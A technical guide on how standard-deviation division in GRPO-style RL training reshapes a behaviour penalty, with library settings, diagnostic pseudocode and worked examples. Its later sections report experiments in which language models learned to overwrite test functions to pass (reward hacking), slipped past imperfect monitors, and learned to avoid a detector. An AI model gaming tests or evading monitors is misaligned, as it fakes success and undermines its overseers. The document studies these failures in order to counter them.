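In the table, the batch divisor more than doubles the total push compared with no division, from −0.05 to −0.11. In practice this difference mostly disappears, because language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and makes each step proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant c multiplies both the first average and the square root of the second by c, so the step stays the same.

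Adam cannot undo the group factors, because it receives only the sum over all prompts, after the division has changed how much each prompt contributes. If the behaviour depended on a single weight, Adam's first step would be the size of the learning rate and have the sign of the total push. The step would be the same with no division as with batch division, and the behaviour would become rarer. With group division, the step would be the same size but in the opposite direction, so the behaviour would become more common.

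The cancellation is exact only if the factor stays constant over the whole run and the small term that Adam adds to its denominator is zero, as stated in the proof in *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training. That term is 0.00000001 by default and seldom matters, but a batch's σ changes from step to step. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in Adam's average of gradients and 0.001 in its average of squared gradients. If σ halves for a single batch, that batch's gradient doubles and Adam corrects for almost none of the increase. If σ halves permanently and the gradients are otherwise steady, the steps nearly double at first and are still about 17% too long after 1,000 updates.

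Dividing by the batch σ weights batches relative to one another, much as dividing by the group σ weights prompts. The effect is weaker because σ varies less between batches of hundreds of prompts than between groups of eight responses. With only a few prompts per batch, the two kinds of division have nearly the same effect.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, also depends on the overall scale. Hugging Face and verl's *Config Explanation* both give a default limit of 1. A divisor below 1 lengthens the gradient, so a run may exceed the limit with a batch divisor but not without one. Clipping the whole gradient preserves its direction but reduces that batch's weight in Adam's averages.

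### What happens to a KL term outside the divisor

Adam also cannot absorb a batch factor that applies to only part of the loss. GRPO usually adds the KL term to the loss directly, so the division by σ does not touch it. If g is the gradient from the rewards and k the gradient of the KL term, whose coefficient is β, the update for one prompt is

g/σ − βk = (g − βσk)/σ

Measured in points of reward, the KL term has a coefficient of βσ. With β = 0.001, verl's default when the term is on, and the example's batch divisor of 0.436, this coefficient is 0.00044. Without the division, it is 0.001. Adam removes the common factor 1/σ but not the σ that multiplies β, so a developer who turns off batch division without changing β makes the KL term 2.3 times as strong relative to both the task reward and the penalty. Multiplying β by the typical σ restores the earlier balance.

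Under group division, the coefficient is 0.0002 on prompt 1 and 0.00058 on prompt 2. If the reference model rarely shows the behaviour, the KL term limits the behaviour, but this effect is weakest on prompt 1, where it gets the most reward.

verl has a separate switch, `use_kl_in_reward`, that puts the KL penalty inside the reward instead. The algorithm then standardises the KL penalty with the rest of the reward, so σ divides it too, and its variation contributes to σ. Two responses with equal task reward will seldom have exactly the same KL penalty, so a small λ no longer cancels completely in a group where all the answers are correct. In Tinker, Thinking Machines adds the KL penalty to the advantage after subtracting the group mean. Tinker does not divide by σ, so β and λ keep the ratio that the developer set.

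### Assumptions behind the push

The push predicts the change in the behaviour only under some simplifying assumptions. One is that the log-odds of a flagged response is a single number θ, shared by all prompts. Another is that the model's skill at the task, with or without the behaviour, stays fixed. If q is the probability corresponding to θ, the derivative of log π with respect to θ is b − q. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, averaging A(b − q) gives the same result as averaging A(b − p), so the push is the gradient with respect to θ.

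Real models have no such single number, and a change on one prompt may carry over only partly to another. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal for much of training on two sets of maths problems, so learning from one prompt had little effect on the others. The overlap grew late in training. This is evidence against a strongly shared tendency in general, but they measured the whole gradient for solving a problem. A habit such as flattery or tampering with tests could be a small shared component of that gradient and barely affect the measured overlap.

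In the two-prompt example, suppose a fraction c of any change in log-odds on one prompt carries over to the other. If c is zero, the behaviour becomes more likely on prompt 1 and less likely on prompt 2 with group, batch or no division. Under group division, it also becomes more likely on prompt 2 once c exceeds about 0.51. With batch or no division, it becomes less likely on prompt 2 for every c up to 1. The average likelihood over the two prompts rises under group division and falls otherwise, whatever the value of c, because both prompts start with half of their responses flagged.

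The formula also describes the first update after sampling, when the model being trained is still the one that generated the responses. Bay and Yearick make the same assumption and leave out PPO-style clipping and the KL term. Hugging Face's library uses each set of responses once by default. The example configuration in verl has a batch of 1,024 prompts and mini-batches of 256, so the last three of the four updates train on responses from a slightly older model. Clipping may then remove some responses from the update, most likely those whose probability has already changed most. Large advantages make such changes more likely.

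Finally, each response must have the same weight per token in the loss. This holds when the program sums the loss over all tokens and divides by their total number. *ReSPO* (2026), which presents a method for training on older responses, notes that this division scales the whole batch by one factor and leaves the responses' relative weights unchanged. The original GRPO loss instead divides each response's loss by that response's length. A flagged response twice as long as the others then has half their weight per token, and the push formula no longer holds exactly.

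### Finding the divisor in TRL, verl and Tinker

The algorithm's name is not enough to identify the divisor. AReaL's configuration table lists "GRPO" with a batch mean and a batch standard deviation and attributes this to *DeepSeekMath*, whose formula uses the group mean and group standard deviation. The same table lists Dr. GRPO with a group mean and no division, and LitePPO with a group mean and a batch divisor.

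| Library | Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | `scale_rewards` | `"group"`: the group's σ | `"batch"`: one σ for the batch; `"none"` or `False`: no division |
| verl, with `algorithm.adv_estimator` set to `grpo` | `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` | `True`: the group's σ | `False`: no division |
| Tinker (Thinking Machines) | none in the tutorial | no division | none in the tutorial |

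In TRL, setting `loss_type="dr_grpo"` changes only how the library averages the loss over tokens. The trainer still divides by the group standard deviation unless the developer also changes `scale_rewards` from its default of `"group"`. The logged `reward_std` does not show which setting is in use, because TRL computes it over the full batch even when the trainer divides by group.

In verl, the developer has to choose GRPO explicitly. `adv_estimator` defaults to `gae`, which is PPO with a value function, and the source code standardises those advantages over all the response tokens it receives. The current configuration page doesn't list `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, but the source code has it. The number of responses per prompt defaults to 1, and with a single response the GRPO code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the raw reward, including the penalty, becomes the advantage.

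Thinking Machines offers an optional filter that removes groups in which every response has the same reward. If every answer in a group is correct but one is flagged, this filter keeps the group, because the penalty makes the flagged response's reward different. A filter based on task accuracy, such as the one Bay and Yearick describe for DAPO, would discard the group and its penalty.

If the settings don't make clear which division is used, a developer can check by passing the rewards from the two-prompt example to the function that computes the advantages. The flagged responses to prompt 1, which have a reward of 0.4, should get an advantage of 1.00 under group division, 0.46 under batch division and 0.20 under no division. Some programs, including verl for GRPO, divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation of n samples, which gives 0.94 under group division and 0.44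 under batch division.

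## How to measure the penalty's contribution during training

To split each response's advantage into a part from the task reward and a part from the penalty, a developer needs the task reward T, the flag b and the divisor the trainer uses. Many programs keep only the merged reward, so the developer has to save T and b before the trainer combines them.

In Wang's experiments with household agents, the code handled the prediction reward and the invalid-action penalty separately, but the runs logged only their batch averages, so Wang could not report how much of the variation each had supplied when every attempt failed. Repeating the runs with other coefficients did not show this either, because λ cancels when either term dominates. Wang had to rely on control runs, which had the same penalty but no prediction reward and never collapsed.

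### Splitting the advantage

The two parts of a response's advantage are

task part = (T − mean(T)) / (σ + ε)

penalty part = −λ(b − p) / (σ + ε)

Their sum should equal the advantage that the trainer computed. The following pseudocode makes this check and calculates the summaries described below.

```
for each group:
    T, b, A = task rewards, flags, trainer's advantages
    D = divisor the trainer used, including ε
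    p = mean(b)

    task    = (T - mean(T)) / D
    penalty = -λ * (b - p) / D
    check that task + penalty equals A to within 0.001

    if 0 < p < 1:
        effective_penalty = λ / D
    push_task    = mean(task * (b - p))
    push_penalty = mean(penalty * (b - p))
    if any A is not 0:
        penalty_share = mean(penalty * A) / mean(A * A)

    save Var(T), p, D and the summaries
```

A "group" here must be the set of samples over which the trainer takes its mean. In Wang's software, for example, mean(T) and p would have to cover the whole pool of steps. If the divisor D is computed over the batch, it is the same for all groups, but each group still has its own means. A third reward term, such as a length deduction, needs its own part in the calculation.

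When the parts do not add up, the pattern of the error usually points to the cause. If every advantage in groups of eight is 0.935 times the expected value, the trainer divides by the sample standard deviation. This is easy to miss. Lambert's lecture defines the divisor with G, but its sample code calls a PyTorch function that uses G − 1 by default. If the ratio changes from group to group, that suggests the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If all the advantages in a group are off by the same amount, the trainer has probably subtracted a batch mean as well.

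Errors that appear only in the largest advantages suggest that the library caps them. NVIDIA's library has settings for lower and upper limits on advantages. Another setting compares each response with the mean of the others, which multiplies the numerator by 8/7 in a group of eight. Documentation can also contain mistakes, as in a worked example in SWIFT's *GRPO*, a guide to another training library. The example has 0-or-1 rewards with a mean of 0.5, but it gives the standard deviation as 0.25, which is the variance, so its advantages are ±2 instead of ±1.

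The calculation is different when rewards are standardised separately. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward by its own group statistics, adds the results and then standardises the sum over the batch. The penalty part is therefore divided first by the flag's standard deviation within the group, then by the standard deviation of the sum over the batch.

### What existing trainers save

The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library (*grpo_trainer.py*) logs the output of every reward function and the final advantage for each response, which is most of the data needed for the split. To log the penalty separately, the developer has to write it as its own reward function that returns −1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise, and give it the weight λ. If a single function returns T − λb, the log contains only the total.

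The log does not include the divisor, but it can be recomputed using the formula in the code. With the default setting, the divisor is 0.0001 plus the sample standard deviation of the group's total rewards. With batch division, the code computes the sample standard deviation of all total rewards in the batch, without first subtracting the group means. Responses to the same prompt are consecutive in the log, so a short script can restore the groups.

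If the detector returns nothing for a response, the trainer adds nothing to the reward, as if the response were unflagged, but leaves that response out of the detector's logged average. The flag rate p must include such responses as unflagged, or the parts will not sum to the total.

When `log_completions` is on, SWIFT saves each response with the output of each reward function, and the developer can add columns such as the advantage. *Training Metrics*, in the documentation for the RLinf library, lists only the maximum, mean and minimum advantage in the batch, which aren't enough to work out how much the penalty contributed.

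The summary metrics in these libraries are less useful, partly because the same name can refer to different quantities. TRL computes `reward_std` over the whole batch, whereas SWIFT computes it within each group and averages the results. For a batch made up of the first section's two groups, with λ = 0.2, TRL's method gives 0.42 and SWIFT's gives 0.27.

*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide, calls the standard deviation of rewards within groups the most important metric for GRPO and uses TRL's `reward_std` to measure it. But `reward_std` also includes differences between prompts. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, `reward_std` is 0.5 even though every advantage is zero.

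The guide also recommends tracking each reward component and warning when a component's standard deviation falls below 0.01, on the grounds that the component no longer provides a learning signal. This threshold fails for a small penalty. If λ is 0.02 and one response in eight is flagged, the penalty's standard deviation is 0.0066, but the penalty supplies the entire signal in a group where all eight answers are correct.

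Another TRL metric, `frac_reward_zero_std`, gives the share of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this means that the group's answers are all correct or all incorrect. But the code tests the total reward, so a group of correct answers with one flagged is not counted. When rewards are divided by the batch's standard deviation, the code tests that standard deviation instead, and the metric stays at zero unless every reward in the batch is the same.

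verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers the training of image-generating diffusion models, lists a similar share along with the average standard deviation over groups. It treats a share that stays above about 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty, and a falling average as an earlier warning. When the reward contains a penalty, a developer who wants to know whether the task has saturated should calculate both from T alone.

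### Summaries to plot

The developer should plot the effective penalty, λ/(σ + ε), only for groups that contain both flagged and unflagged responses. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles show how much it varies between groups, which an average alone would not.

The push is the sum of a task part, Cov(T, b)/σ, and a penalty part, −λp(1 − p)/σ. The task part measures how strongly the task reward favours the behaviour, and the penalty part is never positive. Their batch averages should include groups in which both are zero, because those groups also count towards the size of the batch.

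Another useful summary is the penalty's share of the variance of the advantages:

share = λp(1 − p)(λ − δ) / σ²

This equals the effective penalty times the push, with the sign reversed, so the share is negative whenever the push is positive. A negative share means the penalty has narrowed the differences that the task reward created. The task reward's share is then above 100%, because the two shares add up to 100%.

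Hu and colleagues used a different measure for their example in which one component accounts for 91% of the total. They divided that component's own variance by the variance of the sum and counted the covariances separately. A component's share cannot be negative under this measure, but the shares are hard to interpret when the components are strongly correlated. On prompt 1 of the previous section's two-prompt example, the task reward's share is 625%, the penalty's is 225%, and the covariance makes up the remaining −750%.

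The table shows these summaries for four groups from the earlier sections, using population standard deviations. The last row shows what the push would be for the same responses if λ were zero.

| | 4 of 8 correct, one correct response flagged, λ = 0.2 | 8 of 8 correct, one flagged, λ = 0.2 | Prompt 1, λ = 0.6 | Prompt 2, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective penalty | 0.42 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 1.03 |
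| Push, task part | +0.13 | 0 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Push, penalty part | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.26 |
| Push, total | +0.08 | −0.33 | +0.50 | −0.26 |
| Penalty's share of variance | −4% | 100% | −150% | 26% |
| Push recomputed at λ = 0 | +0.13 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |

In a batch containing only the first two groups, the penalty's average share would be 48%, which describes neither group. The developer should therefore sort the groups into classes by the variance of their task reward and plot each summary separately for each class. With right-or-wrong scoring and eight responses per group, five classes are enough, because the less common outcome can occur only zero to four times. It helps to split the zero class into all-correct and all-wrong groups, since all-correct groups usually become more common as the model learns.

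The same plot should also include the share of groups with no flagged responses, the share with every response flagged, and the share with no variation in task reward. The penalty cannot affect groups of the first two kinds and may entirely control those of the third.

These shares also show how little data the other summaries may be based on. Suppose the model shows the behaviour in 1% of responses, independently of everything else, and a batch has 256 groups of eight. About 20 groups will contain a flagged response. If 44% of groups have uniform task rewards, as Bay and Yearick estimated for Big-Math, about nine of those 20 will have uniform task rewards. With so few groups per update, averages over 20 or more updates are much more reliable than readings from a single update.

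### Additive split and recomputation

The developer could instead measure the penalty's contribution by setting λ to zero, recomputing the advantages for the same responses and taking the difference. The result differs from the additive split because removing the penalty also changes the divisor.

In the group with four correct answers, the flagged response has an advantage of 0.68, which splits additively into a task part of 1.04 and a penalty part of −0.37. Setting λ = 0 raises σ from 0.479 to 0.5 and the advantage to 1.00, so the penalty lowers the advantage by 0.32 in total. This is less than 0.37 because the penalty also reduces σ, which raises the task part from 1.00 to 1.04.

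The additive split divides the update that the trainer used into a task-reward part and a penalty part. Recomputing the update at λ = 0 shows what it would have been without the penalty. On prompt 1, the total push is +0.50 with or without the penalty. The penalty part is −0.75, but the penalty also shrinks the divisor, which enlarges the task-reward part by the same amount. A developer who plotted only the penalty part would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty was working.

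A developer considering a new λ should recompute the advantages at that value. In the all-correct group, removing the penalty changes the flagged response's advantage from −2.65 to zero, but halving λ leaves it at −2.65. Recomputing at λ = 0 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a smaller adjustment.

Girgis and colleagues derive the effect of a small change. For each group they define two sums, written here for one penalty:

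N_R = mean[(T − mean(T)) ψ]

N_k = mean[(b − p) ψ]

where ψ is the gradient of a response's log-probability, ∇ log π(y | x). N_R is the gradient that the task reward would produce without the division, and N_k is the direction that makes flagged responses more likely relative to unflagged ones. The group's update is

g = (N_R − λN_k) / σ

and its rate of change with λ is

∂g/∂λ = −N_k/σ + (N_R − λN_k) Cov(r, b)/σ³

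The first term is the direct effect of a larger penalty. The second comes from the change in the divisor and rescales the whole update, including the task part. When the task reward is constant, the two terms cancel exactly.

All these calculations keep the responses fixed, so they describe only one update. They cannot predict a whole run with a different λ, because the policy would soon produce different responses.

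### From advantages to updates

When the trainer divides each response's loss by its length, the update depends on response length as well as the advantages. In Lambert's example, each token of a 5-token response has a weight of 0.20 and each token of a 10-token response has a weight of 0.10. Averaging over all 15 tokens would give each token a weight of 0.067.

Length weighting can make a penalty stronger or weaker. Suppose the flagged response is twice as long as the others, so that its advantage is halved on each token. In the all-correct group, its advantage goes from −2.65 to −1.32, and the gap to an unflagged response shrinks from 3.02 to 1.70. In the group with four correct answers, its advantage is positive, so halving it widens the gap to an unflagged correct response from 0.42 to 0.76. A developer can log each response's advantage multiplied by its relative weight per token to see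 whether length weighting is strengthening or weakening the penalty.

Ratio clipping also removes parts of the update. Once a token's probability has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token contributes no further gradient. According to SWIFT, this cannot happen if the trainer uses each set of responses for only one update.

Lambert's monitoring table lists a clipped share of 0% as unhealthy and 5–30% as healthy. A share of 0% is a warning sign only when the trainer makes several updates per batch. TRL and SWIFT report the clipped share across all tokens, so the developer has to calculate it separately for flagged and unflagged responses to see whether clipping is weakening the penalty.

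When the trainer makes several updates per batch, it also reuses the advantages it calculated before the first one, even if the model has become much less likely to produce the flagged responses.

The summaries should cover only the samples that reach the loss, because filters can remove whole groups or single responses. Wang's filter for groups in which every attempt failed removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* documents an option to skip groups whose standard deviation is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, this option removes an all-correct group of eight with one flagged response at λ = 0.1, where σ is 0.033, but keeps it at λ = 0.2, where σ is 0.066. λ normally cancels in such a group, but with this filter it determines whether the group is used.

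TRL has an option to leave responses that are cut off at the length limit out of the loss. According to Hugging Face's source code, the rewards for these responses still count towards the group's mean and divisor. If the penalised behaviour makes responses too long, the flagged responses may be left out of the loss while their low rewards still raise the advantages of the others.

When vLLM, a separate program, generates the responses, TRL also corrects for small differences between vLLM's probabilities and the trainer's. By default, it multiplies the loss by a bounded weight. Hugging Face describes an alternative mode that gives zero weight to tokens or whole responses outside the allowed range. The log should include these weights too.

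### Checking gradients and log-probabilities

The push relies on the assumption that a single tendency underlies the behaviour on all prompts. A gradient check does not need this assumption. It uses the separate sums defined by Girgis and colleagues to measure whether the update would make flagged responses to other prompts less likely.

The developer first collects flagged and unflagged responses to prompts that are not in the current batch and calculates N_k for them, which gives a direction h in the space of the model's weights. The developer then runs the training loss on the current batch twice without updating the model, once with the task parts as advantages and once with the penalty parts. The two resulting directions, signed to raise the objective, are N_R/σ and −λN_k/σ, averaged over the groups. Their sum should match the trainer's update direction before gradient clipping and without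 the KL term.

The inner product of h with each direction shows that direction's effect on the behaviour. A positive value means a small step in that direction would make the stored flagged responses more likely relative to the unflagged ones. The value will often be positive for the task direction if the behaviour earns reward, and it should be negative for the penalty direction. If the value for the penalty direction is close to zero, the penalty may be discouraging particular responses in the batch without reducing the behaviour elsewhere.

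The stored responses have to come from other prompts. For a single group, the inner product of N_k with −λN_k/σ is never positive, so a check on that group's own responses would always seem to show that the penalty works.

This check is valid for the first update after sampling. In later updates, clipping depends on the sign of the full advantage, so computing the gradient from the task part alone may clip different tokens. The check also doesn't account for Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient. Because the check needs two extra backward passes and enough memory for several gradients, a developer might run it every 100 updates or on a subset of the weights.

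A before-and-after comparison of log-probabilities is simpler and includes everything that happens between the advantage and the new weights. The developer stores pairs of responses to the same prompts, one flagged and one unflagged, with equal task reward and similar length. The model calculates the log-probability of each before and after one or more updates. The quantity to plot is

mean change for flagged responses − mean change for unflagged responses

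A value of −0.02 means the odds of the flagged response against its partner have fallen by about 2% on average. Only the difference between flagged responses and their partners matters, because the log-probabilities of both may drift as the model moves away from the version that generated the responses.

Lambert's sample code for log-probabilities converts the model's outputs to 32-bit numbers before taking logarithms, then sums over the response tokens, excluding the prompt. The precision matters because a single update may change the probabilities very little. The measurements before and after an update both need to come from the training program. Hugging Face notes that fast-generation programs give slightly different probabilities from the trainer's, and that difference could exceed the effect of the update. Comparing over 10 or 20 updates gives a clearer signal. The stored responses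 need replacing as the model's style changes.

The comparison measures the whole update. To isolate the penalty's contribution, the developer can save the model and the optimiser's state, then make two trial updates from this saved state, one with the normal advantages and one with the advantages recomputed at λ = 0. The difference between the two resulting changes to the model is what the penalty adds at that point in the run, including any effect through the divisor and Adam.

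The table applies when the two parts add up to the trainer's advantage and each reading is averaged over enough updates to be stable.

| Reading | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Almost no group contains a flagged response | The behaviour is rare or the detector misses it. The penalty has almost no effect in either case, and reading a sample of unflagged responses can tell the two apart. |
| Almost every group consists only of flagged responses | Subtracting the group mean removes the penalty, whatever the value of λ. |
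| The total push is positive in groups with task variation | The behaviour gains more task reward than λ takes away. |
| The penalty part of the push is large, but recomputing at λ = 0 hardly changes the total | The penalty has shrunk the divisor, which has restored most of the advantage that it removed. |
| The effective penalty is small in mixed groups and 2 or more in groups without task variation | The uniform groups supply much of the pressure. A smaller λ would weaken the penalty only in the mixed groups. |
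| The penalty's share of variance rises while λ and the flag rate stay the same | More groups have lost their task variation, usually because the model now solves the prompts every time. |
| The push is negative, but stored flagged responses become more likely relative to their partners | Length weighting, clipping, filtering or Adam has changed the update, or its effect does not carry over to other prompts. |
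| Stored flagged responses become less likely, but the flag rate on new responses does not fall | The model may be showing the behaviour in forms that the stored responses do not cover. |
| The flag rate falls, but people reading the responses still find the behaviour | The model has learned to avoid the detector. |

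## What training runs show when the penalty is too weak or too strong

A penalty is too weak if the behaviour spreads despite it, and too strong if it outweighs the task reward or holds the behaviour far below the rate the developer would accept. Published runs show both failures, but few have a matching run without the division by σ, so the division's effect usually has to be calculated.

### A penalty equal to the reward for cheating

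The test-overwriting experiment in *Steering RL Training* includes a run in which the penalty was too weak. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The model solved about 20% of them at the start. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests added 3.0. A response could therefore get the same 3.5 as an honest solution by replacing the test function with one that always passed, which is called a hack below. Each setup ran for 200 updates with three random seeds. Without a penalty, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 updates in every run.

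The researchers then applied a penalty of 3.0 to each response that a monitor flagged, and tested several monitors. With a monitor that was always right, hacking stayed at about 0%, and the model ended up better at programming than one trained without the loophole. A probe that was right about 80% of the time also kept hacking at 0%. The researchers also simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping some of the correct labels. With that monitor, the final hacking rate averaged 15% across three runs, because the model learned to hack in one of them.

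In that run, the monitor missed a few hacks around update 50, which briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the overall average. By about update 100, roughly 50 of the 256 responses in a batch were hacks. A caught hack scored 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, and a missed one scored 3.5. With the monitor catching nine in ten, hacks averaged 0.8, while an ordinary wrong answer scored 0.5.

*Steering RL Training* suggests that a penalty of 4.0 would probably have prevented this, because the average reward for a hack would then be −0.10. It also warns that a larger penalty would do more harm to honest responses flagged by mistake.

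### The failed penalty in one group

A caught hack and a wrong answer both score 0.5. If a group contains nothing else, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from being caught. A single missed hack makes the advantages nonzero. The table shows a group of 16 with six wrong answers, nine caught hacks and one missed hack, under the penalty the researchers used and the one they suggested.

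| | Reward, λ = 3.0 | Advantage, λ = 3.0 | Reward, λ = 4.0 | Advantage, λ = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 6 wrong answers | 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Each of 9 caught hacks | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| The missed hack | 3.5 | +3.87 | 3.5 | +3.40 |
| Sum over the 10 hacks | | +1.55 | | −2.27 |

With λ = 3.0, the missed hack gains more than the nine caught hacks lose in total, so the update favours hacking, whereas with λ = 4.0 it disfavours hacking. The sum over all ten matters because the simulated monitor made its mistakes at random, so the model could not predict which hacks would be missed. The training code, a version of verl, computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which makes all these advantages about 3% smaller.

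Dividing by σ did not cause this failure, because the sums would have the same signs without it (+1.13 and −2.25). In an otherwise all-wrong group, hacking is reinforced on net whenever λ times the share of hacks caught is less than 3.0. If 90% of hacks are caught, this happens for any λ below 3.33.

Mistaken flags on honest responses raise that threshold. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest wrong answers, their average reward falls to 0.2, which makes hacking more attractive. The penalty must then exceed 3.75, so the suggested 4.0 leaves little margin. If the monitor mistakenly flags one of the six wrong answers in the table, the sum for the hacks rises to +2.83 with λ = 3.0 and stays positive, at +0.19, with λ = 4.0.

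A profitable hack does not spread in every run. Only one of the study's penalty runs ended with a hacking rate above 20%, even though hacks would earn 1.4 on average under a monitor with 70% accuracy. Three runs per setup are too few to estimate how often a penalty of this size fails.

### What division does to the first hacks

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more early in training, when hacks are rare and usually occur one to a group. In a group of 16 with one hack and 15 wrong answers that all get the same reward, the hack's advantage is +3.87 if it scores above the wrong answers and −3.87 if it scores below them, however small the difference.

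A caught hack scores above the wrong answers if λ is less than 3.0. A penalty of 1.5 halves the hack's added reward from 3.0 to 1.5, but the advantage is still +3.87, the same as with no penalty. The advantage is zero at λ = 3.0 and −3.87 at λ = 3.01. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage would fall steadily as λ rose, from +2.81 with no penalty to +1.41 at λ = 1.5 and −0.94 at λ = 4.0.

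A penalty equal to the task reward is therefore a poor choice for these groups. A lone hack that the monitor catches has no effect on the model, but one it misses gets the largest possible advantage. A slightly larger penalty would discourage the caught hack as strongly as a much larger penalty would.

The extra penalty has far less effect in groups that also contain correct answers. The next table compares two groups at λ = 4.0, each with two caught hacks.

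| Group of 16, λ = 4.0 | σ | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of a caught hack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 wrong, 2 caught hacks | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| 8 correct, 6 wrong, 2 caught hacks | 1.65 | −0.83 | −1.44 | 0.60 |

With λ = 3.0 the gap would be zero in both groups, because the penalty would just cancel what the hack earned by passing the tests. Only the remaining 1.0 of the penalty separates a caught hack from a wrong answer, and it has five times as much effect in the first group as in the second. With λ = 3.1, the gap would still be 3.02 in the first group but would drop to 0.07 in the second.

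In the mixed group, however, even λ = 3.0 gives each caught hack an advantage of −1.00, because the eight correct answers raise the mean. The penalty of 3.0 is weakest on problems the model cannot yet solve, where hacking is also its only way to earn the reward of 3.0.

### Lighter and heavier penalties over ten seeds

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a later version of the experiment, with ten seeds and 400 updates. It compared penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0, which are 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward. All runs divided by the standard deviation. The light penalties did not reduce hacking. This fits the arithmetic, since a caught hack with a penalty of 1.5 still scores 2.0, four times as much as a wrong answer.

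Wong and colleagues also compared the average rewards for hacking and honest attempts. With a 90%-accurate simulated monitor and a penalty of 3.0, a hack earned 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The figure for honest attempts allows for mistaken flags and assumes that the model solved 35% of problems by the time hacking usually broke out. The penalty was therefore large enough on average, but on a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2, so hacking still earns more.

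Dividing by σ gives these unsolved problems more weight. In the first table's group with λ = 3.0, σ is 0.73, while a group with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers has a σ of 1.5. Relative to the evenly split group, the unsolved problem therefore counts about twice as much as it would without the division. A developer who compares average rewards over the whole batch can miss this effect.

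Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's contribution by dividing its average size by the average size of the other rewards over the first 20 updates. Runs with a higher ratio tended to have less reward hacking (correlation −0.65). The ratio uses rewards before standardisation, so it can be low even if the penalty determines the update in groups where only the penalty varies.

Heavy penalties caused a different failure, in which the model did not hack the tests but stopped giving useful answers. Of 670 training runs, 12 degenerated in this way. This was most common when the penalty rose with the monitor's score and was set at twice the correctness reward. In that setup, 40% of runs avoided hacking but ended with responses such as a function that returned its input.

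The monitor penalised most responses in a group, including many honest attempts that it flagged by mistake. A few useless responses escaped the penalty, so they scored higher than the penalised attempts that failed, and the update made the useless responses more likely. In one run, this continued until no response was correct and the model earned only the reward for valid formatting.

Standardisation can contribute to this degeneration. Suppose the monitor flags 15 honest but wrong attempts and misses one useless response. The useless response gets +3.87 whatever the size of λ, so even a small penalty would strongly favour it. But such groups can't be the whole explanation, because heavier penalties caused more degeneration. Wong and colleagues point out that at the highest weight the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct answer, which left little incentive to solve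 the problem. That effect occurs in mixed groups, where λ does matter.

Mistaken flags also do harm when the model keeps working. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with penalties solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than models trained by discarding flagged responses, at equal monitor accuracy. The study suggests that penalising a whole response also discourages the legitimate parts of its code. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to this effect in groups where every response is correct, because a single mistaken flag there has a large effect at any positive λ.

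### A gridworld in which a tiny weight was enough

In the gridworld of Girgis and colleagues, the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and stepping on one incurred a penalty of 1 before weighting. The agent could see the lava in the 5 × 5 area around it. Each update used eight groups of eight episodes.

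In one experiment, the researchers kept the reward weights fixed during training, tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1, and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. When they added the weighted rewards and then standardised the total, even the smallest positive weight, 0.01, nearly eliminated visits to lava, so raising it a hundredfold could make little further difference. When they standardised each reward separately before adding, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

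This may be because standardisation cancels λ in groups where every episode reaches the goal. In those groups, a weight of 0.01 penalises lava as strongly as a weight of 1, and they become more common as the agent improves.

The agent also usually lost nothing by walking around lava, because the reward for reaching the goal was the same however long the route was. With enough training, any positive weight should therefore favour avoiding lava, even without standardisation. But both methods used the same task and weights, so this does not explain why their results differed. The comparison is good evidence that standardising the total made a small weight act faster or more strongly. A run with no division would have shown how much of the effect came from the divisor.

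Adding a battery penalty with a weight of 0.1 did not change the pattern. When the researchers standardised the total reward, the agent avoided lava as much as before. When they standardised each term separately, it visited lava more often at lava-penalty weights up to 0.5, because the two penalties and the goal competed.

In the other experiment, the algorithm adjusted the weights during training. Lava and low battery each had a violation limit of 1%. The algorithm raised a penalty's weight when its violation rate was above the limit and lowered it when the rate was below. With the total standardised, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned weights were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limit, and results varied less across the five seeds.

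Cancellation may also explain why lowering the weight did not help, because a lower weight leaves the effective penalty unchanged in groups where only lava varies. Girgis and colleagues instead point to the larger, noisier weights in standardised units.

In a version with only the lava limit, this excess caution made the final agent worse at reaching the goal when the total was standardised. In another version, with limits of 1% for lava and 10% for low battery, the penalties rose so sharply after small increases in violations that the agent often failed to reach the goal.

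### Length penalties on wrong answers

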